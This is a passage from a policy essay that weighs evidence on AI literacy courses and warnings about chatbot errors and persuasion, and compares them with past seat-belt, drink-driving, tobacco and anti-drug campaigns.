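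The completion rate is about three times the 2021 rate for Elements of AI. The live sessions may have helped, but people who sign up for scheduled sessions may also be more committed than those who join a free course they can start at any time.

Without a comparison group, before-and-after results from people who finished the course cannot show how much of the change it caused. Participants may also have read news about AI, tried new products or talked to colleagues during those weeks.

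We also can't learn much from the finishers' results about the 174 people who registered but did not finish. For example, if finishers gained 0.6 points on a five-point scale and everyone else gained nothing, the average gain among all registrants would be only 0.3 points. People who feel they are learning may also be more likely to stay. If so, even those who dropped out halfway would probably have gained less from the full course than the finishers did.

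The course may have measured literacy by asking participants to rate themselves. Kasinidou and colleagues reported improvement in awareness, use and evaluation but no significant change in ethics, and these are the four parts of a widely used questionnaire in which people rate their own AI literacy. If they used it, the improvement is in self-ratings, which barely correlate with test scores. People who finish the course know they are supposed to have improved and may rate themselves higher as a result. Learning about AI can also lower self-ratings if it makes people realise how little they knew.

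More positive attitudes towards AI after a literacy programme are not clearly a sign of success. Someone who feared a harmless spam filter may have good reason to feel better about AI after learning how it works, but someone else may simply have become less suspicious of a chatbot that still makes mistakes. Testing whether participants can tell right AI answers from wrong ones would distinguish these cases.

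A waiting list would solve several of these problems. The organisers could let a randomly chosen half of the registrants start first, then test everyone, including dropouts, before the other half began. This would turn the evaluation into a randomised trial at little extra cost.

### Measuring what people do afterwards

Researchers have also measured behaviour in a digital literacy project. Stanford's Social Media Lab made 15- and 45-second videos that teach people to check online information, for example by opening new tabs to compare how other sites present it. Stanford Impact Labs' *Can Digital Literacy Interventions Build AI Know-how?* reports that, in small experimental groups, about a quarter of older adults often used these techniques in their own browsing, and that browsing data showed the quality of what they read improved.

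The team then ran the videos as YouTube advertisements, which reached more than 10 million viewers. Field studies found that the videos improved digital literacy at a cost of $0.22 per person. They taught a few specific habits, which are much easier to observe than general competence. The lab's work on AI is still at an early stage.

| Programme | Reach | Completion | Knowledge gained | Behaviour changed |
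|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements of AI | More than 2 million sign-ups | 15.9 per cent in 2021 | Exercises, but no starting test to compare with | No figures on the course's site |
| AI Leap | About 12,500 student accounts in the first year | Not applicable, as the app has no end point | Trial under way | Use of AI tools, but not how well people judge the output |
| Kasinidou and colleagues' course | 343 registrations | 169 people | Higher questionnaire scores among finishers | Questionnaire answers about use, not observed behaviour |
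| Stanford's digital-literacy videos | More than 10 million viewers | Not reported | Improved digital literacy | Browsing data |

### Do programmes teach adoption or judgement?

Some critics worry that these programmes mainly teach people to adopt AI. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia argue that, because Britain has no credible national programme, the public relies on materials from technology companies, which have an interest in making AI attractive and turning learners into customers. They call for a public strategy that companies help with but do not dictate. Duarte also has a stake, since her organisation, We and AI, worked with the Scottish government on a free course.

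Counting chapters or units gives a rough measure of how much of a curriculum concerns risk. In Elements of AI, one of the six chapters (about 17 per cent) covers the impact of AI. Only one of that chapter's three units is mainly about social implications, such as bias and the loss of privacy. Of the other two, one discusses predicting the future and one summarises the course. The unit on social implications is one of 18 in the course, or about 6 per cent.

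Two of the five areas in the US Department of Labor's framework, evaluating output and using AI responsibly, are mainly about risk. They focus on what can go wrong when workers use AI themselves, not on what employers might do to workers with it.

Counting topics can underestimate what a course teaches about judgement. A machine learning lesson that explains why biased examples produce biased decisions may improve students' judgement more than a vague chapter on ethics.

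The organisers' own statements are better evidence for the criticism. The head of AI Leap's student programme acknowledged in Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* that the programme at first treated AI literacy mainly as skill in using applications and giving them suitable tasks. After talking to students, the organisers now want it to cover AI's effects on society, the environment and democracy as well. MinnaLearn also sells employers a course that takes under an hour, which it promotes as training for "capable, safe AI adoption".

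Companies have a commercial interest in AI Leap, because giving teachers premium ChatGPT and Gemini accounts makes them familiar with those products before competing ones. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's launch announcement, *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, includes Anthropic's statement of support, which came from its head of business development. OpenAI also helped create the measures that researchers are using in the trial of an app built on its own product. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* defends this work by arguing that most existing methods rely on narrow signals, such as test scores, and miss how students learn with AI over time.

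The organisers reply that students had already adopted AI. Before AI Leap, between 64 and 90 per cent of Estonian students used commercial tools for schoolwork, so keeping AI out of schools would not have stopped them from using it. Visak describes the app as a guided alternative to commercial models, and the programme does not aim to increase use for its own sake. In ERR News' *Students say our model is annoying but full of potential*, he welcomes students who have thought carefully about AI and decided not to use it.

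Students' reactions to the app support this reply. They rated it 3.07 out of 5 on average, and their most common complaint was that it asks too many questions instead of answering. A company trying to win over teenagers would probably have built something they liked more. The programme also has some safeguards against its suppliers. OpenAI cannot use students' conversations to train its models, and its agreement expires in February 2027, so AI Leap is inviting bids for the next contract. AI Leap has also published an overview of an independent risk analysis by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which covers technology partners, teaching and data use.

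These are good answers to the charge that AI Leap is mainly an advertisement, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. Some students prefer chatbots that give them the answer at once, and OpenAI also makes one of those. A trial that measures learning might not show whether the programme also makes students more likely to pay for ChatGPT later. Researchers without a stake in the product could track students' later use of AI and test whether they have become better at judging its answers or just accept more of them, right or wrong.

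## Experiments on whether teaching changes how people use AI

Teaching people to reject more of an AI's wrong answers can leave them worse off if they also start rejecting right ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. A user makes a correct decision by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The table compares three imaginary users.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
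|---|---|---|---|
| Untaught | 76 | 14 | 82 |
| Taught general distrust | 60 | 8 | 72 |
| Taught discernment | 75 | 6 | 89 |

The distrustful user catches 6 more errors than the untaught user but also rejects 16 more correct answers. In a trial that counted only accepted errors, both courses would look successful.

Whether distrust improves decisions depends on how often the AI is wrong. In this example, distrust lowers acceptance of right answers by 20 percentage points (from 95 to 75 per cent) and of wrong answers by 30 (from 70 to 40 per cent). Decisions would improve overall if fewer than 60 of the 100 answers were right. Researchers who make half the answers wrong, so that they can observe enough errors, may therefore make distrust look more useful than it would be in ordinary use.

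The distrustful user is better off if accepting a wrong answer does at least 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This could easily be true of a question about mixing medicines, but not of a request for a synonym.

### Learning to reject wrong answers

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The 19 in the taught group read about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The 17 in the control group read only a general introduction. All the pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was wrong for four of the puzzles, and pupils decided whether to use it.

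The taught group accepted 48.7 per cent of the wrong solutions and the control group 55.9 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the taught group rejected 36.8 per cent of the right solutions, compared with 19.1 per cent in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Overall, the taught group judged 57.2 per cent of the solutions correctly and the control group 62.5 per cent. If both groups behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 80 per cent of the time, they would judge about 61 and 74 per cent of its answers correctly.

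This looks like general distrust, but the study is too small to show that such lessons cannot reduce over-reliance. Its results are compatible with anything from the text lowering acceptance of wrong solutions by about 27 percentage points to raising it by about 13. Researchers would need about 250 pupils in each group to have a good chance of detecting a seven-point difference. The lesson was also very short, as taught pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the text.

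Rejecting a wrong solution did not mean that pupils had found the mistake. In the 69 cases where they rejected a wrong solution and then chose from four other answers, they picked the right one 22 times (32 per cent), not much better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Pupils who took longer to decide tended to accept fewer solutions, both wrong and right.

Urging people to be sceptical may be no better. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the German research collaboration TRR 318, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Participants classified images with advice from an AI that became less accurate as the experiment went on. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

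Puppart and Aru cite studies with more encouraging results. Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that people relied less on bad advice after reading a short warning that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. Morrill and Noetel reported in 2023 that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and Bo and colleagues reported the same in 2024 for reminders to verify the AI's information. Chiang and Yin's warning may have worked because it specified when to be suspicious, unlike a general call for scepticism. Puppart and Aru also suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments.

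A longer lesson with practice produced results closer to discernment. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 76 French pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop and 40 others did not. The workshop covered how chatbots produce text and why they make mistakes. Pupils then practised in small groups, predicting whether a request would get a useful answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the request.

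Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested request, and half of these requests left out information that the chatbot needed. Pupils from the workshop used 51.5 per cent of the incomplete requests, compared with 66.7 per cent in the other group. The groups did not differ significantly in their use of the complete requests, at 74.4 per cent for workshop pupils and 79.2 per cent for the others. After using an incomplete request, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent in the other group. The workshop pupils' final answers were also modestly better.

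The evidence for discernment is weaker than these figures suggest. The workshop seems to have affected poor suggestions more than good ones, but that difference was not statistically significant when tested directly, so pupils may have become warier of all suggestions. Classes attended according to their timetables rather than by random assignment, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Pupils had to spot a badly written request, which may be easier than spotting a false statement in a fluent answer.

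### Deciding which health questions to ask

People who ask a chatbot about their health often cannot tell whether its answer is right. They may still be able to learn which questions are too risky to leave to it.

Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested this with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT but had no university education. The researchers randomly assigned participants to watch an animation, look at images with the same messages, or see neither. All participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions. The riskier questions included what a blood test result meant and whether symptoms called for a doctor. The safer ones included what a blood test measures and general questions about a condition.

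| Average score | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask riskier questions (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Intention to ask safer questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 4.13 | 3.70 | 3.14 |

The animation reduced people's intention to ask ChatGPT riskier questions by about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect for a short video, but had no detectable effect on their intention to ask safer ones. It also lowered their trust in ChatGPT. Lower trust can evidently go with more selective use, though the trust scores alone could have suggested that the animation discouraged people from using ChatGPT altogether.

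Ayre and colleagues caution that people may not act on their stated intentions. The materials also told participants which kinds of question were risky, so the trial may mostly show that participants remembered the advice and agreed with it. Someone with a worrying blood test and a two-week wait for an appointment might ask ChatGPT anyway. The advice will also need updating, because the researchers based it on what ChatGPT could do between November 2023 and May 2024.

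*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared more detailed warnings with the one-line disclaimer that chatbots commonly display. Of the 500 American participants, 116 saw only the disclaimer. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card described a risk, gave an example of a bad health answer and explained what was wrong with it. All participants then saw the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

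The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations. Contrary to Zhou and colleagues' prediction, they did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without). Cards about health risks reduced trust more than cards about AI risks in general. Adding an explanation of why chatbots make such mistakes had no significant effect on trust or confidence.

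A good lesson might lower people's confidence if they were too sure of their judgement beforehand, so failing to raise it is not necessarily a flaw. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether participants' decisions improved, so the trial cannot show whether their confidence was justified.

The cards made people somewhat more selective. Participants who read them were less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition. Their preferences hardly changed for advice on healthy habits or for emotional companionship. Companionship was the only use for which participants consistently preferred chatbots, whatever they had read. People may be harder to dissuade from using chatbots for companionship than for medical questions because they aren't looking for a fact that could be wrong.

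### Warnings about persuasion

A chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false, by giving them only one side of an argument. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning about this in two randomised experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. The warning was a few sentences long and said that chatbots can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The control groups saw no warning.

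Participants gave their opinion on a political issue, exchanged at least three messages with a chatbot that tried to change their opinion, and then gave it again. The first experiment, with 1,992 people, was about housing policy, and participants also chose which of two organisations should receive a donation. The second, with 1,216 people, covered 15 political issues, and some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for.

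Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 37 to 60 per cent. The effect was smaller when they averaged points on a 100-point scale instead of percentages. By that measure, the warnings reduced the change by 2.1 points, compared with an average change of 8.4 points in the control groups. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference beyond the general warning.

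General trust in AI did not fall significantly, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that the warning protected people specifically against political persuasion. That is plausible, but every chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade. Because none was balanced, the trials cannot show whether a warning also makes people ignore fair arguments. It is also not always a mistake to change one's mind about housing policy after hearing a good argument.

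The warning also appeared just before the conversation, and an organisation using a chatbot to manipulate voters would have no reason to display one. People would need to remember an earlier lesson, or the platform hosting the chatbot would have to warn them. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, taught people about persuasion through a game called LLMimic. Players act as a language model going through three stages of training, in which they predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and choose the answer that would earn a higher reward. They also see how a model can learn stereotypes and write persuasive messages. The researchers randomly assigned 141 American adults to the game and 133 to a video on the history of AI.

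Afterwards, the players rated their AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 on average, and the video group rated theirs at 51.4. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, possibly because the video also discussed AI's limitations. The literacy scores are only self-ratings, but Fan and colleagues also observed what participants did next.

Each participant encountered one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money from them without stating a cause, and the third recommended hotels and promoted some as "Featured". The odds of being persuaded were 42 per cent lower among the players than in the video group. For example, if half the video group gave in, about 37 per cent of the players would. The estimate is imprecise, as the data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of anywhere from 4 to 65 per cent.

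Persuasion was less successful in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, which could mean the game made people harder to persuade in general. Among those who paid, players gave more to the charity than the video group ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the manipulative chatbot ($43.18 compared with $60.82), which Fan and colleagues cite as evidence of discernment. But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the game may have changed who refused, so they are weak evidence that players could tell a good cause from a bad one.

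### Evidence from lessons on judging online content

Researchers have tested lessons on spotting false posts and news stories with larger samples. Ofcom's *Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026) reports a trial by the British communications regulator with 6,000 adults. Each saw a simulated social media feed with ten true posts and five false ones, judged each post true or false, and stated their confidence from 50 to 100. The score for a post was:

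score = confidence, if the judgement was correct

score = 100 − confidence, if it was wrong

Someone who was 80 per cent sure and right scored 80, and someone who was 80 per cent sure and wrong scored 20.

Ofcom compared a control group with 11 combinations of three measures. The first was a short quiz that participants took before seeing the feed, with instant feedback and tips for spotting false posts. The second was a reminder of the tips halfway through. The third was a label on the false posts, attributed to fact-checkers, an AI or other users. The trial was adaptive, so after each round Ofcom assigned more of the next participants to the combinations that were doing best. In the last round it compared only the leading combination with the control group.

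The combination of quiz, reminder and fact-checker label did best, raising the average score by 4.9 points from 65.5. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the quiz. In the earlier rounds, people who took only the quiz averaged 70.0, compared with 68.0 for those who saw only the labels and 65.6 for the control group. The quiz group scored higher than the label group even though the labels marked which posts were fake.

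With the best combination, people correctly identified 13.8 percentage points more of the false posts. None of the combinations significantly reduced overall accuracy on true posts, but it fell slightly with the measures that helped most on false posts, and people did significantly worse on some individual true posts. Ofcom acknowledges that the quiz may work partly by making people more suspicious of everything.

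A small drop in accuracy on true posts matters more in ordinary feeds, where false posts are rarer than in the trial. A third of the trial's posts were false, but Ofcom cites an estimate that false content made up 6 per cent of news consumption during the 2016 American presidential election. At that rate, losing 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on true posts would offset a gain of 13.8 points on false ones, leaving the total number of correct judgements about the same. The trial was probably too small to rule out such a drop. The quiz might still be worthwhile if believing a false post does more harm than doubting a true one.

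Who delivers a lesson may also matter. *Building resilience to misinformation in communities of color* (Lee, Moore and Hancock, 2024) evaluated training that the non-profit PEN America designed with Black, Latino, Asian American and Native American community groups. The training taught people to compare sources and search for the origin of an image, among other skills. The paper covers two studies with 370 participants in total. In one, the community groups recruited participants for public workshops. In the other, a survey company recruited Latino adults, and the researchers randomly assigned them to receive the training or not.

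Participants in both studies understood the skills better afterwards, but only those recruited by the community groups became better at telling true news from false. Stanford Impact Labs says this suggests that trust in the messenger matters as much as the type of training. Trust may well matter, but the studies also differed in other ways. People who come to a public workshop have chosen to learn, and they can encourage each other. Only the randomised study had a control group, and it found no improvement in judging news. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would need to give the same lesson to similar people and randomly vary who delivers it.

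### What kind of teaching works

The next table applies the opening example to these trials. A lesson that builds discernment should change people's behavior only where caution is needed.

| Trial | Where caution was needed | Where it was not | When tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | No significant change in wrong solutions accepted | More right solutions rejected | Same session |
| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | Fewer poor suggestions used | No significant change | Two days later |
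| Ayre and colleagues | Lower intention to ask riskier questions | No significant change | Same survey |
| Zhou and colleagues | Less preference for chatbots on medical questions | No significant change for healthy habits | Same session |
| Orchinik and Rand | Smaller changes of opinion | Not tested | Same session |
| Fan and colleagues | Less money for the manipulative chatbot | Fewer donors to the charity | Same session |
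| Ofcom | More false posts identified | No significant change overall | Same session |

Lessons on specific things to be cautious about, such as vague requests, questions about test results or one-sided arguments, worked better than general reminders that AI makes mistakes. This is probably because someone who knows only that a chatbot is sometimes wrong can't tell which answers to check. A lawyer who has learned that chatbots invent legal cases, for example, knows to look up the cases they cite.

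Practice with feedback also looks promising. The French workshop and Ofcom's quiz both had people make judgements and then see how they did, whereas the Estonian pupils only read a text. But the Estonian lesson was much shorter and the puzzles may have been harder, so practice may not explain the difference in results. A trial could test this by giving two groups the same content for the same length of time, with exercises for only one of them.

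The case for teaching people how language models work is weaker. Zhou and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding such explanations to their cards. LLMimic focuses on how models learn, but it also teaches people about persuasion directly, and the trial did not test the two parts separately. Explaining how models work could still help people recognise a failure that no course had warned them about, but none of these trials tested this.

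### How long the effects last

The longest gap between teaching and testing in the table is two days, in the French workshop. The other trials measured effects in the same session, when people were unlikely to have forgotten the lesson and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. These trials are evidence that teaching can change how people respond to AI, but not that the change will last through a month of ordinary use.

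The effects of teaching may well fade. A warning about persuasion could become less effective with repetition, as computer security warnings do, and people could come to see checking as unnecessary after an AI gives them a run of right answers. A short reminder once a month might work better than a longer lesson taught once, but this would need testing.

Being corrected by an AI does not seem to build the skill either. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether items were true or false before, during and after conversations with a chatbot, in sessions over four weeks. They became more accurate while the chatbot was helping them. But their accuracy after the conversations, without its help, declined steadily over the four weeks, and faster than their accuracy before the conversations. The researchers suspect that short-term dependence on the AI or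 mental fatigue was partly responsible.

The result shows that doing well with help can hide a lack of progress, so a school that teaches pupils to evaluate chatbots should test them without the teacher's prompts. It is not evidence that the effects of lessons fade, because these conversations corrected people's beliefs but were not designed to teach them how to judge claims.

### Outcomes without evidence

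None of these trials followed people's everyday use of AI, so they cannot show whether someone who has taken a course checks more of a chatbot's answers at work three months later, or checks the ones that matter. They also did not measure whether participants shared less private information or became less dependent on companion chatbots.

AI agents pose a different problem from any in the table. A user who lets an agent delete files or send emails needs to judge an action before it happens, sometimes within seconds. Learning to spot a bad answer may not prepare people for this. The trials also did not test whether the effects of teaching spread through a workplace. If a trained employee asks colleagues whether they have checked their figures, the course could have a larger effect than her own decisions suggest. She could also stop checking because nobody else does it.

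Larger samples will not fill these gaps if researchers keep measuring the same outcomes. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register experiments in advance, lists a trial with 3,000 to 4,000 planned participants, some of whom will receive a tutorial on AI skills. The trial's main outcomes are participants' intentions and policy preferences.

A more informative trial would randomly assign people to take a course or not. Participants would agree to have errors planted in the AI output they see at work, about as often as real errors occur. Researchers would record both the errors people accept and the good answers they reject. Testing after a week, three months and a year would show how quickly any benefit fades and when people need a refresher.

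## What tobacco, road-safety and anti-drug campaigns achieved

Researchers tested the AI lessons within two days. Campaigns on seat belts, drink-driving, tobacco and drugs ran for years, and evaluators could often measure belt use, crashes and smoking instead of asking people about their intentions. These campaigns provide the best long-run evidence on cultivation, although laws, prices and products often changed at the same time.

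### Seat belts

Early campaigns asked drivers to wear seat belts voluntarily. American radio and television stations broadcast such appeals in 1971. Fleischer (1972), in *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety*, concluded from 22,000 vehicle observations and 2,000 telephone interviews that the appeals had little effect. Robertson, Kelley and colleagues (1974), in *A controlled study of the effect of television messages*, showed belt messages to households on only one cable of a two-cable television system built for market research. They found no significant difference in belt use between drivers from the two sets of households. Because the study had a comparison group, an outside event is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

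More intensive campaigning achieved little more. In *Promoting the use of seat belts*, the Wessex Positive Health Team (1980) studied six months of health education through television, radio and the press in the south of England. Belt use rose by up to 5 per cent immediately after the campaigns, but the increase lasted only among women drivers, and overall use in front seats stayed at around 35 per cent. After Britain made front-seat belts compulsory in January 1983, use rose to over 90 per cent.

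Seat-belt use among drivers and front-seat passengers on the San Carlos Apache Reservation in Arizona rose from 19 per cent in 2011 to 47 per cent in 2013, after the tribe allowed police to stop a car because someone in it was unbelted. According to *Reducing Motor Vehicle-Related Injuries at an Arizona Indian Reservation*, use had been below 20 per cent in every year from 2004 to 2011. It reached 30 per cent during the three months when police only gave warnings and 43 per cent over the rest of 2012. The study had no comparison group, but a sudden rise after so many flat years is hard to explain without the law.

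Publicity can make enforcement more effective, since police can stop only a small share of drivers. *Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes in Upstate and Long Island New York* describes Click It or Ticket, an American programme that starts with news coverage, continues with paid advertising, and ends with two weeks of conspicuous policing. *Use of mass media campaigns to change health behaviour*, a review by Wakefield, Loken and Hornik (2010), reports that belt use rose from 63 to 80 per cent in North Carolina, and that a version in Washington state raised it from 83 to 95 per cent. The advertisements had a new message, that drivers without belts would get a ticket.

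Education may still have helped by making the laws acceptable. The early trials couldn't detect this effect because they measured what drivers did, not which laws they would support. Laws without enough support were at risk of repeal, and voters in Massachusetts and Nebraska repealed theirs in 1986.

### Designated drivers

In late 1988 the Harvard School of Public Health began asking Hollywood writers to popularise the designated driver, the person in a group who agrees to stay sober and drive the others home. Over four television seasons, more than 160 prime-time programmes mentioned the idea, often in a line or two of dialogue. In Gallup polls, the share of respondents who said their group chose a designated driver all or most of the time rose from 62 per cent just before the campaign to 72 per cent in mid-1989. Deaths in alcohol-related crashes fell by about 30 per cent between 1988 and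 1994.

We cannot tell how much of that fall the campaign caused. Deaths had been falling before it began, and Hingson (1996), in *Prevention of Drinking and Driving*, credits new laws with much of the progress since the early 1980s. States raised the drinking age to 21, allowed officials to revoke licences without a trial, and lowered legal alcohol limits. The campaign was also national, so there was no similar population that had not seen it to compare.

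The polls are better evidence that the phrase and the practice spread, though people may have exaggerated after seeing on television what responsible friends do. More designated drivers need not mean less drunk driving, because some groups pick whoever has drunk least. A 2005 review by Ditter and colleagues included one evaluation of a population-wide campaign. More people said that they always chose a designated driver, but respondents did not report significantly less driving after drinking or riding with drivers who had been drinking.

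Wakefield and colleagues consider the evidence mixed for designated-driver campaigns and strong for drink-driving campaigns combined with enforcement. But when a campaign runs alongside enforcement, it is hard to tell what the publicity adds. In a later systematic review by Yadav and Kobayashi (2015), nine of the 19 studies covered campaigns of this kind.

Communities that want fewer deaths may not need to separate the effects of publicity and policing. Six Massachusetts communities spent $1 per inhabitant a year on a local coordinator, policing, publicity, police training and pupil-led lessons. Over five years, fatal crashes fell by 25 per cent and alcohol-related fatal crashes by more than 40 per cent relative to the rest of the state, according to *Community Prevention of Young Adult Drinking and Associated Problems*.

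### Tobacco

The American "truth" campaign began in 2000, funded by a legal settlement between cigarette manufacturers and 46 states. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* describes its advertisements as showing risk-taking young people who presented facts about how tobacco companies marketed cigarettes and obscured their harm. A teenager could reject cigarettes to rebel against the companies rather than to obey adults.

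About 23 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 17 smoked when the campaign began, and 9 per cent did in 2013, according to *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking*. The campaign can't be credited with the whole decline, because manufacturers had raised prices by 45 cents a pack in November 1998 to pay for the settlement, and many states later increased taxes and banned smoking in more places.

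In *Evidence of a Dose—Response Relationship Between “truth” Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking*, Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005) tried to isolate the campaign's effect by comparing areas that received different amounts of its advertising. Smoking among pupils in grades 8, 10 and 12 fell from 25.3 per cent in 1999 to 18.0 per cent in 2002. They attributed about 22 per cent of the fall to the campaign, or 1.6 of the 7.3 percentage points, which still represents many teenagers. The estimate assumes that they adjusted for everything else that differed between areas with more and less advertising. One of the researchers, Cheryl Healton, also headed the foundation that ran the campaign.

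Florida had started its own "truth" campaign in 1998, but the campaign's budget fell from $78 million to $1 million by 2003. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* reports from telephone surveys that smoking later rose again among those aged 16 and over. Other factors could explain the rise in one state, but Wakefield and colleagues cite several studies in which the benefits of tobacco campaigns shrank after the advertising stopped, while cigarette marketing and addiction persisted.

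Wakefield and colleagues rate the evidence for tobacco campaigns as strong. They draw on reviews of about 120 studies, and some of these found a benefit even after adjusting for other tobacco policies. But they find little evidence that campaigns reduce drinking in general, which they attribute to heavy alcohol marketing and the acceptance of drinking as normal. They also say that advertisements about second-hand smoke may persuade few smokers to quit directly but increase support for smoke-free rules, which then lead some to quit.

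Tobacco companies also ran campaigns telling young people not to smoke. Young people who had seen more of Philip Morris's advertisements had stronger intentions to smoke. Wakefield and colleagues suggest that the advertisements gave few reasons not to smoke beyond the viewer's age, which made smoking look like an adult privilege. The finding is a correlation, but it is a reason to be wary of letting an industry write its own warnings.

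### Anti-drug education

Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.) began in Los Angeles in 1983 and spread to more than three-quarters of American school districts. A police officer usually taught 17 weekly lessons on drugs and resisting peer pressure. Pan and Bai (2009), in *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review*, combined 20 studies that compared D.A.R.E. pupils with others. They expressed each result as:

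d = (D.A.R.E. average − comparison average) / standard deviation

D.A.R.E. had an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations on drug use and 0.10 on outcomes such as self-esteem and attitudes to drugs. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.20 small. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.05 means the average D.A.R.E. pupil did better than 52 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if the programme had no effect. For self-esteem and attitudes, studies with longer follow-ups and more rigorous statistics found smaller effects.

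Lynam, Milich and colleagues (1999), in *Project DARE*, followed up 1,002 people at age 20, ten years after they had taken either D.A.R.E. or a standard drug-education course. The D.A.R.E. group did no better on any outcome. This does not show that drug education is useless, because both groups had received it. Parents and teachers still liked the programme, so organisers of AI courses should not treat good reviews as evidence that pupils will behave differently.

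The US government spent nearly $1 billion on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign between 1998 and 2004. *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) summarises an evaluation that Congress required. Researchers interviewed a nationally representative sample of young people up to four times between September 1999 and June 2004, including 8,117 in the first round. They asked about marijuana, then played recent advertisements to find out which ones the participants remembered.

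More than 94 per cent of participants reported seeing or hearing anti-drug messages at least monthly, and the typical participant did so two or three times a week. Yet marijuana use was the same in 2004 as in 2000, and those who had seen more advertisements were no less likely to use it. In one comparison, 82.3 per cent of those who had seen fewer than four advertisements a month firmly intended to avoid marijuana at the next interview, against 78.4 per cent of those who had seen 12 or more.

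The evidence of harm is tentative, as Hornik and Jacobsohn say. Nobody assigned young people to see more or fewer advertisements, and those who remembered more may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Comparing them with those who remembered fewer could also miss a benefit that spread to everyone through conversation, but marijuana use would then probably have fallen unless something else was pushing it up. Constant warnings may have done harm by making drug use seem common, much as signs about stolen wood seem to have encouraged theft at Petrified Forest.

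Frightening campaigns can also give people false beliefs. After a British campaign against heroin in the 1980s, a survey of people aged 13 to 20 found that 95 per cent had heard of the campaign and that they felt less likely to accept heroin from a friend. According to *Just say know*, more of them also wrongly believed that heroin inevitably kills its users.

The two American programmes fared differently after their poor results. Congress gave the media campaign $60 million for 2008, $70 million less than requested, partly because of *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a review by GAO, the congressional watchdog. The government also rebranded the campaign to link avoiding drugs with independence. Michael Slater and colleagues, quoted by Drug Policy Facts, associate the new version with lower marijuana uptake and find no sign of the earlier harm. D.A.R.E. adopted a new curriculum after 2012 and,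 according to *D.A.R.E./keepin’ it REAL elementary curriculum*, still reaches more than 1.2 million American pupils.

### Car safety as a product people could demand

Most of these campaigns tried to change users' behaviour, but Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* blamed carmakers for deaths that the industry attributed to bad driving. It began with the unstable handling of the Chevrolet Corvair. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president apologised to a Senate subcommittee. That September, President Johnson signed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for new cars, including a requirement to fit seat belts.

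Political pressure made cars safer before consumer demand did. Ford advertised safety features in 1956, but Chevrolet outsold it that year, and many in the industry concluded that safety did not sell. Buyers at the time had no independent way to compare how well two cars would protect them. Nader's book helped change the law, but so did rising traffic deaths, Senate hearings that were already under way, and the revelation that General Motors had spied on him.

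Crash-test ratings later let buyers compare cars. The American government began publishing results in 1979 from tests at 35 miles an hour, 5 more than its legal standard required. In 1993 it replaced technical scores with ratings of one to five stars. A 1994 government study found that in head-on collisions between cars of similar weight, drivers of cars that did well in the tests were about 20 to 25% less likely to die than drivers of cars that did badly.

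Manufacturers also responded to ratings. When a European programme published its first results in 1997, carmakers protested that no car could earn four stars for protecting adults, but a Volvo did so within months. The Rover 100 got one star and went out of production within a year. It was already an old design with falling sales, so the rating may only have hastened this.

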